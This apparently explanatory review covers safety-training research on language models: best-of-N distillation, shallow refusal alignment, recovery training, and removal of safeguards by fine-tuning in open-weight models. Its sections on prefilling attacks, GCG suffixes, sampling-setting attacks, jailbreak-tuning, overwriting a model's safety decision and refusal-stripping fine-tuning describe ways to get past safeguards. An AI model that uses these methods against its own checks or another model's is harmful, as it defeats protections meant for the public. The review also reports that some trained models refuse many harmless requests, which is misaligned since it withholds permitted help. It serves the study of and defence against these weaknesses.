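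On Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model, J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL divergence than the standard RL algorithm REINFORCE at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND for several other open-weight models, including Gemma 1.1. The only safety result Sessa and colleagues mention is that the 7-billion-parameter Gemma 1.1 outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct, another company's model. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of Gemma's safety came from distillation.

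### BoNBoN and WIND

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, uses the best and worst of each set of answers. One part of the training is supervised fine-tuning on the best. The other part widens the gap between the two by a fixed target. With $n$ answers per prompt, the log of the ratio between the best answer's probability and the worst's should rise, on average, by

$$(n-1)\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n-1}\right)$$

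This is 18.2 for $n = 8$. The second part alone can reach its target by making both answers less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls further. In Gui and colleagues' tests, the lost probability tended to go to very long answers. Adding the supervised part prevents this by keeping the best answer likely.

BoNBoN was tested on a model with 2.8 billion weights, using summaries and a dialogue dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. It did much better than fine-tuning on winners alone. Other preference-training methods could match its win rate (the share of comparisons in which the new policy's answer beats the starting policy's), but only with much larger side effects, such as answers nearly twice as long. In one example, a user asked for a list of dirty words. The starting model replied "how about this?" and the BoNBoN model declined.

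*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* has the same target as BOND but uses only the backward KL. *Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) introduces WIND, which aims instead for the point that repeated rounds of best-of-N would eventually reach. It proves that this point is an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete to write higher-scoring answers. WIND solves a simpler version of the game. Without a KL penalty, the solution to this version is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Yang and colleagues report that WIND matches or exceeds J-BOND's results with less sampling and less training compute. But without a KL penalty, endless rounds of best-of-N make the policy's distribution collapse, possibly onto a harmful answer that was scored too highly.

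### What the policy learns from the reranker

Like a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a distilled policy has no scorer to filter out its mistakes on unfamiliar prompts. If the training prompts were all in English, for example, the policy might not apply the constraint in other languages, even ones in which the reward model scores responses accurately. Sessa and colleagues measured how closely a policy matched best-of-N only on news summarisation, so their results are weak evidence about unfamiliar or hostile requests.

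The policy may also be unable to learn everything that the reward model can recognise. In *Learning to Choose or Choosing to Learn*, Seamus, Raman and colleagues mathematically compared fine-tuning a generator on good examples with training a reward model to choose among its answers, using the simple task of generating bit strings. When the models being trained could represent the correct solution, fine-tuning coped better with long answers. Otherwise, which approach did better depended on how the models fell short.

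Most of the evidence for distillation consists of rewards and win rates, which don't measure how many answers are harmful. Gui and colleagues proved that best-of-$n$ beats a single answer from the same policy with probability $n/(n+1)$, or 89% for best-of-8, if no two answers have the same score. This holds for any policy, including one that answers a prompt harmfully every time, so a distilled policy could have a high win rate and still be dangerous. Gui and colleagues also used one reward model as the ground truth for both training and testing, so their win rates could not show that model's mistakes.

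*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) came closer to measuring safety. The researchers trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model, on harmlessness data with several methods, including BOND and BoNBoN. A larger model, which agreed with human harmlessness preferences 77% of the time, then judged how often the trained model's single answers beat the starting model's. The researchers' own method did better than BOND and BoNBoN at a given KL divergence. But these results are relative and don't include the share of answers that remained harmful.

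### Policies trained to work with a reranker

The main purpose of *InfAlign* is almost the opposite of distillation. If a product will always use best-of-N, its developer can train the policy to write good sets of drafts rather than good single answers. Such a policy can be more dangerous when it runs without the reranker, because its training allowed bad drafts that the reranker would discard.

The RL method in *The Best of N Worlds* (2025), which credits each draft with the highest reward in its group, shows how this happens. Suppose the drafts in the running example are grouped in fours, with a reward of 1 for safe drafts and 0 for harmful ones. A safe draft always receives a credit of 1. A harmful draft does too unless the other three are also harmful, so it receives full credit 99.2% of the time. Training therefore does little to make harmful drafts rarer.

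Balashankar and colleagues get a similar effect by changing the reward. They draw 100 answers to each training prompt from the starting policy and use them to convert every reward into a rank $u$ between 0 and 1. They then use ordinary RL to maximise a function of this rank, with the usual KL penalty. For best-of-4, $e^{10u}$ works almost as well as the best possible function. Moving from the bottom rank to the median adds 147 to this reward, and moving from the median to the top adds about 21,900. BOND's logarithmic reward instead mainly pushes the policy to avoid the worst answers.

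The table applies Balashankar and colleagues' formulas to two ideal policies, each 0.64 nats from the starting policy. The harm rates assume that 20% of the starting policy's answers are harmful and that these answers have the lowest scores.

| | Trained to imitate best-of-4 | Trained for use with best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate over the starting policy, both using best-of-4 | 80% | 90% |
| Win rate over the starting policy, single drafts | 80% | 74% |
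| Harm rate with best-of-4 | almost 0 | 0.007% |
| Harm rate of a single draft | 0.16% | 9% |

The second policy looks better with the reranker in place, but removing the reranker makes its harmful answers more than a thousand times as common. Balashankar and colleagues also found analytically that rewards suited to best-of-N are not the best ones for single answers. They did not report how a real model trained for best-of-N behaves without it, and their single-answer tests used policies trained for single answers.

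In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma 2B on mathematics for best-of-32 with a learned scorer. Its accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8% with best-of-32 and from 22% to 26% with a single answer. They suggest that training with many drafts helped the model explore and find better solutions. The starting model was usually wrong, so both figures had plenty of room to rise. A safety-trained policy that already answers most prompts safely may not benefit in the same way.

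Other experiments have found the opposite. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) cites cases, including code generation, in which training a model to succeed at least once in several attempts lowered its success rate on a single attempt. On any one prompt, improving the single-attempt success rate also raises the chance of succeeding in several attempts. The paper attributes the conflict to interference between prompts, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. It warns that such training is risky when a single answer has to be right. This would be the case for a policy that may lose its reranker.

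*Compute Aligned Training* (2026) gives a further derivation of training for best-of-N. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the resulting policy as a source of proposals for best-of-N rather than "a sampler on its own". A developer who publishes such a policy's weights without the reward model therefore releases a component that was not meant to answer users directly.

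Balashankar and colleagues also trained against a "worst-of-N" attacker, who draws many answers and keeps the most harmful. This is a realistic threat once weights are public. The reward for this training is $-e^{-10u}$, which penalises the lowest-ranked answers most. On the harmlessness data, the trained policy's worst answers beat the starting policy's up to 5% more often than with the best competing method. In the ideal calculation above, a policy trained this way would almost never write a harmful answer, even in a single draft with no reranker.

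## Why learned refusals are often shallow

A reranker scores finished answers, so it can reject one that begins well but turns harmful later. Without the reranker, the policy lacks this check. If training has mainly taught the policy to begin with a refusal, little stops it from producing harmful content once an answer has begun another way.

In a hypothetical example, a model that hasn't had safety training opens 20% of its answers to a dangerous request with a refusal and 80% with an offer to help. Of the answers that open with a refusal, 2% are harmful, compared with 85% of the others, so the overall harm rate is 68%. Safety training then raises the share that open with a refusal to 99% but doesn't change how the model continues after either opening. The harm rate drops to 2.8%, and the model looks safe in an ordinary test, but answers that open with "Sure, here is" are still harmful 85%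 of the time.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for training that mainly changes the first few tokens of answers, and reported signs of it in Llama-2 and Gemma.

### Measuring the change token by token

To locate the effect of safety training, Qi and colleagues compared each safety-trained ("aligned") model with the base model it came from. At each position $k$ in an answer, they calculated the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

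$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

Here $v$ runs over every token in the vocabulary, and $y_{<k}$ is the answer so far. In the invented example, this per-token KL is 1.54 nats at the opening and zero afterwards.

The researchers used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to generate harmful answers to 330 harmful instructions from the HEx-PHI benchmark. They then gave both models the same answers, so the measurement shows how differently the aligned model would continue an answer that was already harmful. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher in the first few tokens than later.

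In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues report that the divergence for the newer Llama 3.1 8B starts at about 1.8 and falls to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Safety training therefore had some effect at later positions, but a much smaller one.

A low divergence doesn't prove that the opening controls the rest of the answer, so Qi and colleagues also tested this directly. The aligned Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96% of its answers to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers supplied openings of this kind to the base models, which had no safety training, most of the harmful answers disappeared:

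| Opening supplied | Harm rate, Llama-2-7B base | Harm rate, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues after its opening words, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making those openings more common.

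Harmful openings had the opposite effect on the aligned model. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered harmfully by itself, but it did 42% of the time when its answer began with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and 57% of the time when it began with the first 40. Safety training at later positions may explain the 43% of 40-token cases that were not harmful, or those continuations may have been harmless even without it.

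This is the prefilling attack that Lin and Zhang used to compare reward-guided policies. People who run downloaded weights can always choose how an answer starts and which sampling settings to use. Unusual settings make unusual openings more likely. An attack that varied only these settings succeeded on 55% of the HEx-PHI instructions.

### Why later tokens change so little

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace shallow refusals to what they call "autoregressive consistency", a language model's tendency to continue an answer in the direction it has already taken. This tendency keeps ordinary answers coherent, but it also lets a base model finish a refusal with little help once one has begun.

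Training has little to correct where the model already predicts the right token. In supervised fine-tuning, the upward push on the correct token's raw score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later word 99%, the push is 0.95 on the first word and 0.01 on the later one.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Its central assumption is that for any small number $\epsilon$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the base model is almost certain of every next token in the training answers:

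$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_t) > 1 - \epsilon \qquad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

The assumption applies to harmful answers as well as refusals. The theorem also requires the following:

- Training starts from the base model and takes a fixed number of gradient-descent steps, using supervised fine-tuning or DPO (direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model).
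- The gradient of the training loss is bounded, and so is the sensitivity of late-position predictions to changes in the weights.
- The step size stays below a limit that shrinks as the number of steps grows.

Under these conditions, the trained model's next-token probabilities after $t_c$ stay close to the base model's.

Real text doesn't meet the central assumption. Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They consider this high for open-ended language, where many wordings are possible, and say it supports a softer version of the assumption. But at $p = 0.5$ the push is still 0.5, about half of what an unlikely first word receives. The condition on step size also limits how far the weights can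 move in total, which by itself favours small changes. The theorem explains why learning should be weaker at later positions, but not why it should almost vanish there.

The same reasoning predicts that a harmful passage can redirect an answer at any point. Lyu and colleagues tested this by inserting a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it then gave harmful answers more than 75% of the time, even after a long initial refusal.

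### Does the explanation extend to reinforcement learning?

The theorem does not cover reinforcement learning, but Qi and colleagues offer an informal reason to expect the same outcome there. Once the policy has learned to open with refusals, it rarely writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one. Bach and colleagues argue that learning signals weaken at later positions in all the standard methods, including reinforcement learning. However, their derivation starts from the loss for predicting fixed text, which reinforcement learning does not optimise.

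Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, analyses that objective itself: expected harm, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, plus the KL divergence from the base model. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ then contributes the following to the gradient of expected harm:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y_t}\big(h_t, \; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

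The covariance is taken over the possible choices of token $t$. It is zero if every choice leads to the same expected harm, which is why GRPO's penalties on harmless words cancel out on average. Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which harm is fully settled, and proves that later tokens contribute nothing to this gradient.

The result is therefore shallower when the outcome is settled earlier. Young measures this by the variance in harm that each token resolves. In the running example, where 20% of answers are harmful, the total variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the first token settles the outcome, it accounts for all 0.16. Suppose instead that half the answers begin with a token that always leads to a safe answer, and 40% of the other half turn out harmful. The first token then accounts for only 0.04, and the remaining 0.12 provides a training signal for later tokens.

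For small $\lambda$, Young shows that the per-token KL after training is at most proportional to $\lambda^2$ times this variance. The simplest version of the proof treats each position as having its own parameters. In a real model, all positions share weights, so training on early tokens also changes the model's predictions for later ones. Young proves that beyond the harm horizon, these changes are uncorrelated with harm. A high per-token KL late in an answer therefore doesn't by itself show that the policy has learned to recover from a bad start.

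That complicates the interpretation of *SAVeR$^2$*, which used verifiable rewards to train reasoning models for safety. Its per-token KL stayed high throughout the answers on safety data and low on general data. This suggests that training with rewards can change more than the opening of an answer, but a test of recovery would be more convincing.

Young's analysis contains no experiments and treats the measure of harm as fixed and correct. In practice, that measure comes from a reward model, which may also rely on how an answer begins. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (*Shallow Preference Signals*) trained reward models and DPO policies on truncated answers and found that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are often concentrated in the early tokens. A reranker built on such a reward model could also miss harm that appears late in an answer.

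The direct measurements of per-token KL can't settle the matter either, because Meta trained Llama-2-Chat with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and the measurements don't separate their effects.

### Where refusal sits inside the network

Other researchers have studied which parts of a model's activations and weights produce a refusal. Per-token KL instead shows which parts of the answer change.

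*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported the best-known result, that shifting a model's activations along one direction makes refusal more or less likely. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones.

*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) found that a small share of neurons accounts for much of the effect of safety training. Copying the activations of about 20,000 neurons from a DPO-trained model into a version with only supervised training recovered more than 90% of DPO's safety performance. These neurons were 3% to 6% of the total in the three models tested, and random sets of the same size did significantly worse. *Alignment may be localized*, a LessWrong post, similarly reports that the effect of preference training in one model is concentrated in a few circuits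 in the middle layers.

The training method affects how concentrated the refusal signal is across a model's layers. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 or 9 billion weights in three ways: on plain refusals and helpful answers, on the same kind of data with written reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a method that learns from preferences. In the Llama and Qwen models, the refusal signal peaked in the middle layers after plain supervised training and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

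Spreading refusal out did not always make a model harder to attack. On one set of attacks, the Gemma model gave harmful answers 31% of the time after plain training, 7.9% after training with reasoning and 0% after ORPO. But the ORPO version refused 32% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 0.8% for the reasoning version. Nguyen and colleagues did not test online reinforcement learning, so their results don't show where it would put refusal.

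These findings do not prove that all safety behaviour is superficial. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that findings about localised refusal apply to particular models and interventions, and do not establish a model's overall safety. Refusal is also only one part of safe behaviour. Work cited by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that a model may detect harm separately from refusing, so it may still detect harm after its refusals are disabled. Orgad and colleagues found that safety training had also reorganised the weights behind harmful answers, which goes beyond changing a response's opening words.

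### Training the policy to recover

If training includes no answers with harmful openings, an obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues wrote examples in which an answer starts harmfully, then breaks off into a refusal, which is incoherent text that people would rarely write unprompted. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful instructions, with the refusal coming immediately half the time and after 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer the other half. They also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's usefulness.

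With five harmful tokens in place, the share of harmful answers fell from 42% to 2.8%, and with 40 tokens it fell from 57% to 4.5%. The per-token KL rose at later positions. The success rate of attacks that varied the sampling settings fell from 55% to 11% on HEx-PHI. GCG, which searches for a string of text to add to the request, still succeeded 18% of the time, down from 37%. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

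Lyu and colleagues argue that this teaches recovery in too few places. In their version, training tries a harmful passage at 32 random points in a refusal, picks the point where the model is most inclined to continue the harm, and teaches it to return to the refusal from there. They compared three ways of further training Llama-2-7B-Chat, using harmful passages of 25 to 100 tokens in the tests:

| Further training on | Harmful answers, passage at the start | Harmful answers, passage inside a refusal |
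|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75–84% | 77–86% |
| Recoveries from a bad opening | 4–21% | 18–34% |
| Recoveries from any point | 7–21% | 3–6% |

Training on more examples of ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training on bad openings helped much more against bad openings than against passages elsewhere. It also helped less as the passages got longer. The training passages had 50 tokens, and the 21% failure rate came from tests with 100-token passages.

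Young gives a theoretical account of why such training works. Adding a penalty for failing to recover creates a learning signal even beyond the harm horizon. In the ideal solution, a penalty of strength $\beta$ adds $\beta$ to the log-odds that the next token begins a recovery. If the base model would begin a recovery 1% of the time, a $\beta$ of 5 raises the probability to 60%. If it would do so one time in a million, the same penalty raises the probability only to 0.015%. Deep inside a harmful answer, where recovery is very unlikely, the penalty may have to be impractically large.

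Bach and colleagues instead target tokens that are more probable under the base model than under the aligned model. They first lowered the probability of these tokens during generation, which cut the success rate of prefilling attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 47.5% to 0.2%. This method requires running the base model alongside the aligned one, so removing the base model would remove the protection, just as removing a reranker does. They then trained a similar correction into the weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, this cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 23% to 0.5%, slightly below the 0.8% they measured for Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

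### Safety checks learned in pretraining

Recovery training comes after a model has already learned to continue harmful text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) started earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of general text. They split the text into segments of up to about 100 words, had a small classifier label each one "Safe" or "Unsafe", and inserted the labels into the text, with an end-of-text marker after each "Unsafe". The model learns to judge what it has just written and to stop if it judges the text unsafe. Later fine-tuning uses the same format.

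This resembles an output filter, but the policy's own weights do the checking, so removing an external reward model wouldn't remove the check. The resulting model, which has 1.7 billion weights and was pretrained on 100 billion tokens of text, resisted prefilling and GCG attacks better than both a conventionally trained model and SafeLM, a model pretrained on filtered and rewritten data.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the labels had to be included from the start of training. A model trained with them throughout recognised 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model given them only after pretraining. The model trained with labels throughout was also less likely to stop making the checks under attack. It raised slightly more false alarms, as 95% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, compared with 98% for the other model.

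Removing harmful text from the pretraining data was less effective in a small artificial world of drugs and their effects, where harm meant telling a user which drug would cause a given injury. Models that had never seen such statements could still infer them from descriptions of side effects, and prefilling attacks succeeded 31% of the time. Adding safety labels to the same data lowered this to 7.6%, but most of the protection disappeared when users could fine-tune the model and run it however they liked, as they can when its weights are released.

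### Making the safety decision first

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach to deepening. They argue that if a few early tokens steer the whole answer, an explicit safety decision is best placed there. Their model assesses what the user wants, writes a decision to comply or refuse, and then replies. They trained it by reinforcement learning on conversations that spread a harmful request over several messages. In one version, the reward was 1 if the decision matched the conversation's known label and the reply wasn't empty, so training needed no reward model.

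The table gives the average share of safe replies on five sets of such attacks, and the share of harmless XSTest requests the model refused.

| | Safe replies, Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless requests refused, Llama 3.1 8B | Safe replies, Qwen3-8B | Harmless requests refused, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| New format, no training | 66.3% | 8.0% | 71.8% | 14.8% |
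| New format and training | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

Most of Llama's gain came from the training, while the format alone accounted for more than half of Qwen's. Attacks written by people remained harder to resist, and the trained Llama model replied safely to only 58.5% of them. General abilities barely changed, but both models refused many more harmless requests.

The per-token KL divergence between the models with and without this training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. When Ma and colleagues overwrote the decision, replies became safer in some cases and less safe in others. Forcing a "refuse" decision produced a safe reply every time, even before training. Someone who runs the weights could therefore try to overwrite the decision, or leave out the system prompt that asks the model to make one.

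## How well trained-in safety withstands further fine-tuning

Removing a system's reranker leaves any safety training in its policy intact, but further training can remove that too. Researchers use "tampering" to mean changing a model's weights or internal representations in ways that can weaken its safety training, whether or not anyone intends to weaken it.

### How TamperBench measures the damage

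In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. They came from the Llama-3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and included five specially hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Six of the methods fine-tune the model on harmful examples, and two fine-tune it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. The ninth alters the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

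The damage from fine-tuning depends heavily on the training settings, so a single run can make a model look more robust than it is. For eight of the nine fine-tuning methods, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings on each model and kept the most harmful result for each pairing of model and method. The ninth method needed too much compute for this search and ran with only one group of settings, so its comparatively mild effect on the larger models may be an underestimate.

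A trial counted only if the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can select models that agree to everything but have lost much of their ability. In one such case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

The harmfulness score comes from a benchmark called StrongREJECT. A judge, in this case GPT-4o-mini, records whether the model refused a harmful request and rates the answer from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

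$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{(\text{specificity} - 1) + (\text{convincingness} - 1)}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, a vague answer rated 2 on both scales scores 0.25, and a detailed, persuasive one can score 1. The average is therefore not a harm rate. An average of 0.5 could mean that the model refused half the requests and answered the rest as harmfully as possible, or that it gave mediocre help with all of them.

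### Results across the 21 models

In every model, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and no special hardening, the worst-case scores were between 0.86 and 0.90. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across the malicious methods. It still refused about 10% of harmful requests, but its answers were rated 4.8 on average for both specificity and convincingness.

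A form of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains on harmful examples together with wording like that of a jailbreak prompt, was the most damaging method overall. It produced the highest score in 14 of the 21 models and averaged 0.84. Plain fine-tuning on harmful examples scored 0.82, so an attacker would gain little from the more elaborate method.

A high score after tampering doesn't always mean that a lot of safety was lost. Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 0.90, but it had scored 0.64 before tampering. A model can also score lower because its answers are worse, even if it doesn't refuse more often. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base 0.84, mainly because the smaller model gave worse answers; the two refused about equally often.

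Larger models were no safer than smaller ones after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples, according to a preliminary test with 30 trials per pairing of model and method. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, where higher scores mean less safe. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B. The test covered only one or two methods per model.

### Whether post-training helps

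Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, usually includes safety training. If that training made models harder to tamper with, chat models should end up less harmful than their base versions after the same tampering. This was true of Qwen3, but Llama-3 chat models ended up more harmful than their base versions. The table gives average scores after malicious tampering from a second judge, a small model trained to reproduce StrongREJECT scores. This judge generally gave lower scores than GPT-4o-mini did.

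| Model | Base version | Post-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The ratings from GPT-4o-mini suggest why. After tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused 15% of harmful requests, compared with 9% for its base version, and gave somewhat less useful answers. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models refused equally often, but the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers. Post-training had taught it to follow instructions, and it kept that skill after tampering removed most of its refusals.

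Hossain and colleagues present the difference between the families cautiously, and most of the gaps are small. The companies' post-training methods also differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part of Qwen3's training helped.

### Accidental loss from harmless fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own customer emails may weaken the model's refusals, even though it probably wants to keep them. Researchers describe this as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on something new loses something it learned earlier.

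TamperBench imitated this by fine-tuning on passages from books, with no harmful examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then averaged 0.35, compared with 0.85 after malicious tampering. However, the researchers again kept the most harmful of 40 trials, so a company that fine-tunes a model once, without looking for the most damaging settings, could well do less harm.

Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) studied a more typical case in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 general instructions with answers, then gave it 700 harmful prompts. A reward model rated the harmfulness of its answers at 2.37 on a scale from 0 to 4. They repeated the experiment with some safety examples added to the training data, most of them refusals or other safe answers to harmful requests. The last column of the table shows how often the model gave an unsafe answer to a separate set of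 jailbreak prompts.

| Safety examples added, chosen at random | Harm score | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 51% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 27% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 14% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 7% |

The choice of examples mattered too. With 150 refusals spread evenly across different kinds of harm, the harm score was 1.19 instead of 1.48. With 1,000 examples, choosing them carefully made little difference. Adding too many safety examples led the model to refuse harmless requests.

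These figures compare fine-tuned models with each other, so they show how much safety data helps rather than how much safety the fine-tuning removed. Adding safety data does seem to be an easy precaution, since 250 examples increased the training data by only 1.25%. But it's up to whoever does the fine-tuning to add them, and a developer that has published its weights can't make them do so.

### Why fine-tuning undoes safety training

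*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) explains the loss of safety by tracking the probability that a model answers safely at each step of supervised fine-tuning. Each step makes the answers in the training data more likely and the model's other likely answers less likely. If a model refuses almost every dangerous request, its likely answers to those requests are refusals, so fine-tuning on other answers makes refusals less likely.

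Their formula is easiest to follow in the simplest case, where answers are one token long and the model trains on the same prompt that is used to test it. If $s$ is the probability of a safe answer, a small training step changes it in proportion to

$$s(1-s)\Big[(1-s)\,C_h - s\,C_s + p_s - p_h\Big]$$

The concentration $C_s$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of the safe answers, after scaling those probabilities to add up to 1. It is 0.5 if the model has two equally likely safe answers and 0.05 if it has twenty. $C_h$ is the same quantity for harmful answers. The terms $p_s$ and $p_h$ measure how much the training data overlaps with the model's safe and harmful answers. The concentration terms form what the researchers call the rebound force, and the overlap terms form the driving force.

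Suppose a model is safe 99% of the time, with two equally likely refusals and a hundred equally likely harmful answers. The rebound force is about −0.5. While safety training continues on the same two refusals, the driving force is +0.5 and the model's safety stays roughly the same. If the developer switches to data that overlaps with neither group of answers, the driving force disappears and the rebound force makes the model less safe. With twenty refusals instead of two, the rebound force would be a tenth as strong.

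The factor $s(1-s)$ is small when the model is nearly always safe, so safety declines slowly at first. In this example, it falls about twelve times as fast once the model is safe only half the time as it does at the start. A brief check early in fine-tuning could miss the decline.

Harmless fine-tuning doesn't use the dangerous prompts, so its effect on safety depends on how much the learning carries over to them. The full formula represents this carryover with a matrix of similarities, which the researchers assume stays roughly stable during training. The evidence for that assumption comes from supervised fine-tuning of base models over limited periods, and the assumption may not hold for a policy whose safety came from reinforcement learning.

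In their experiments, less varied training data led to a stronger rebound, as the formula predicts. After later training weakened the models' safe behaviour, the models also relearned it faster than they had first learned it. Safe behaviour that seems lost can therefore leave a trace in the weights. This helps a developer who wants to restore that behaviour, but it doesn't protect people from a downloaded copy whose owner doesn't want to.

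Huang and colleagues contrast their account with two older kinds of explanation. One kind, the geometric account, divides each weight change into a part that affects safety and a part that doesn't, and attributes the loss of safety to updates that do too little to preserve safe behaviour. It describes what happens to the weights but does not directly describe how the probabilities of different answers will change.

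Other researchers argue that models drift back towards their pretraining behaviour. Pretraining uses far more text than safety training, so on this view further training first disturbs what the model learned from safety training. However, tampered models don't simply turn back into base models. Hossain and colleagues read ten responses from each of several models and found that the untampered base version of Llama-3-8B often continued a harmful prompt without answering it, while the tampered chat version answered directly all ten times. The chat version had been fine-tuned on direct answers to harmful requests, so this result does not rule out drift after harmless fine-tuning.

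### OpenAI's worst-case study

If attackers can remove a model's refusals, the danger of releasing it depends on what the model can do without them. OpenAI tried to measure this for gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with expert staff and computing time worth at least a million dollars, who can retrain gpt-oss but cannot build a comparable model from scratch.

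The researchers first trained a version of the model to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly 0%, while its performance on general benchmarks held up. They then trained other versions to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

In biology, the released model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it always refused. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model still fell short of experts on another test, which asked models to find errors in laboratory protocols.

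The retrained version scored one point better than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the others. Tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, put the two about level. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach that level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

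The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so the researchers had no refusals to remove, and any improvement from the training was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

The study therefore supports a claim about gpt-oss's capabilities, and its results for refusals agree with TamperBench's. The researchers say they may have underestimated the worst case, partly because they used small training datasets and simple software tools. They did not retrain the other open-weight models they compared with the retrained gpt-oss, which makes those models look weaker than they could be. They also warn that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

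### Open-weight models in late 2026

Open-weight models have become much more capable since then. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it in June 2026. It was about as capable overall as a closed model released six months earlier, and about as capable in cybersecurity as one released four months earlier.

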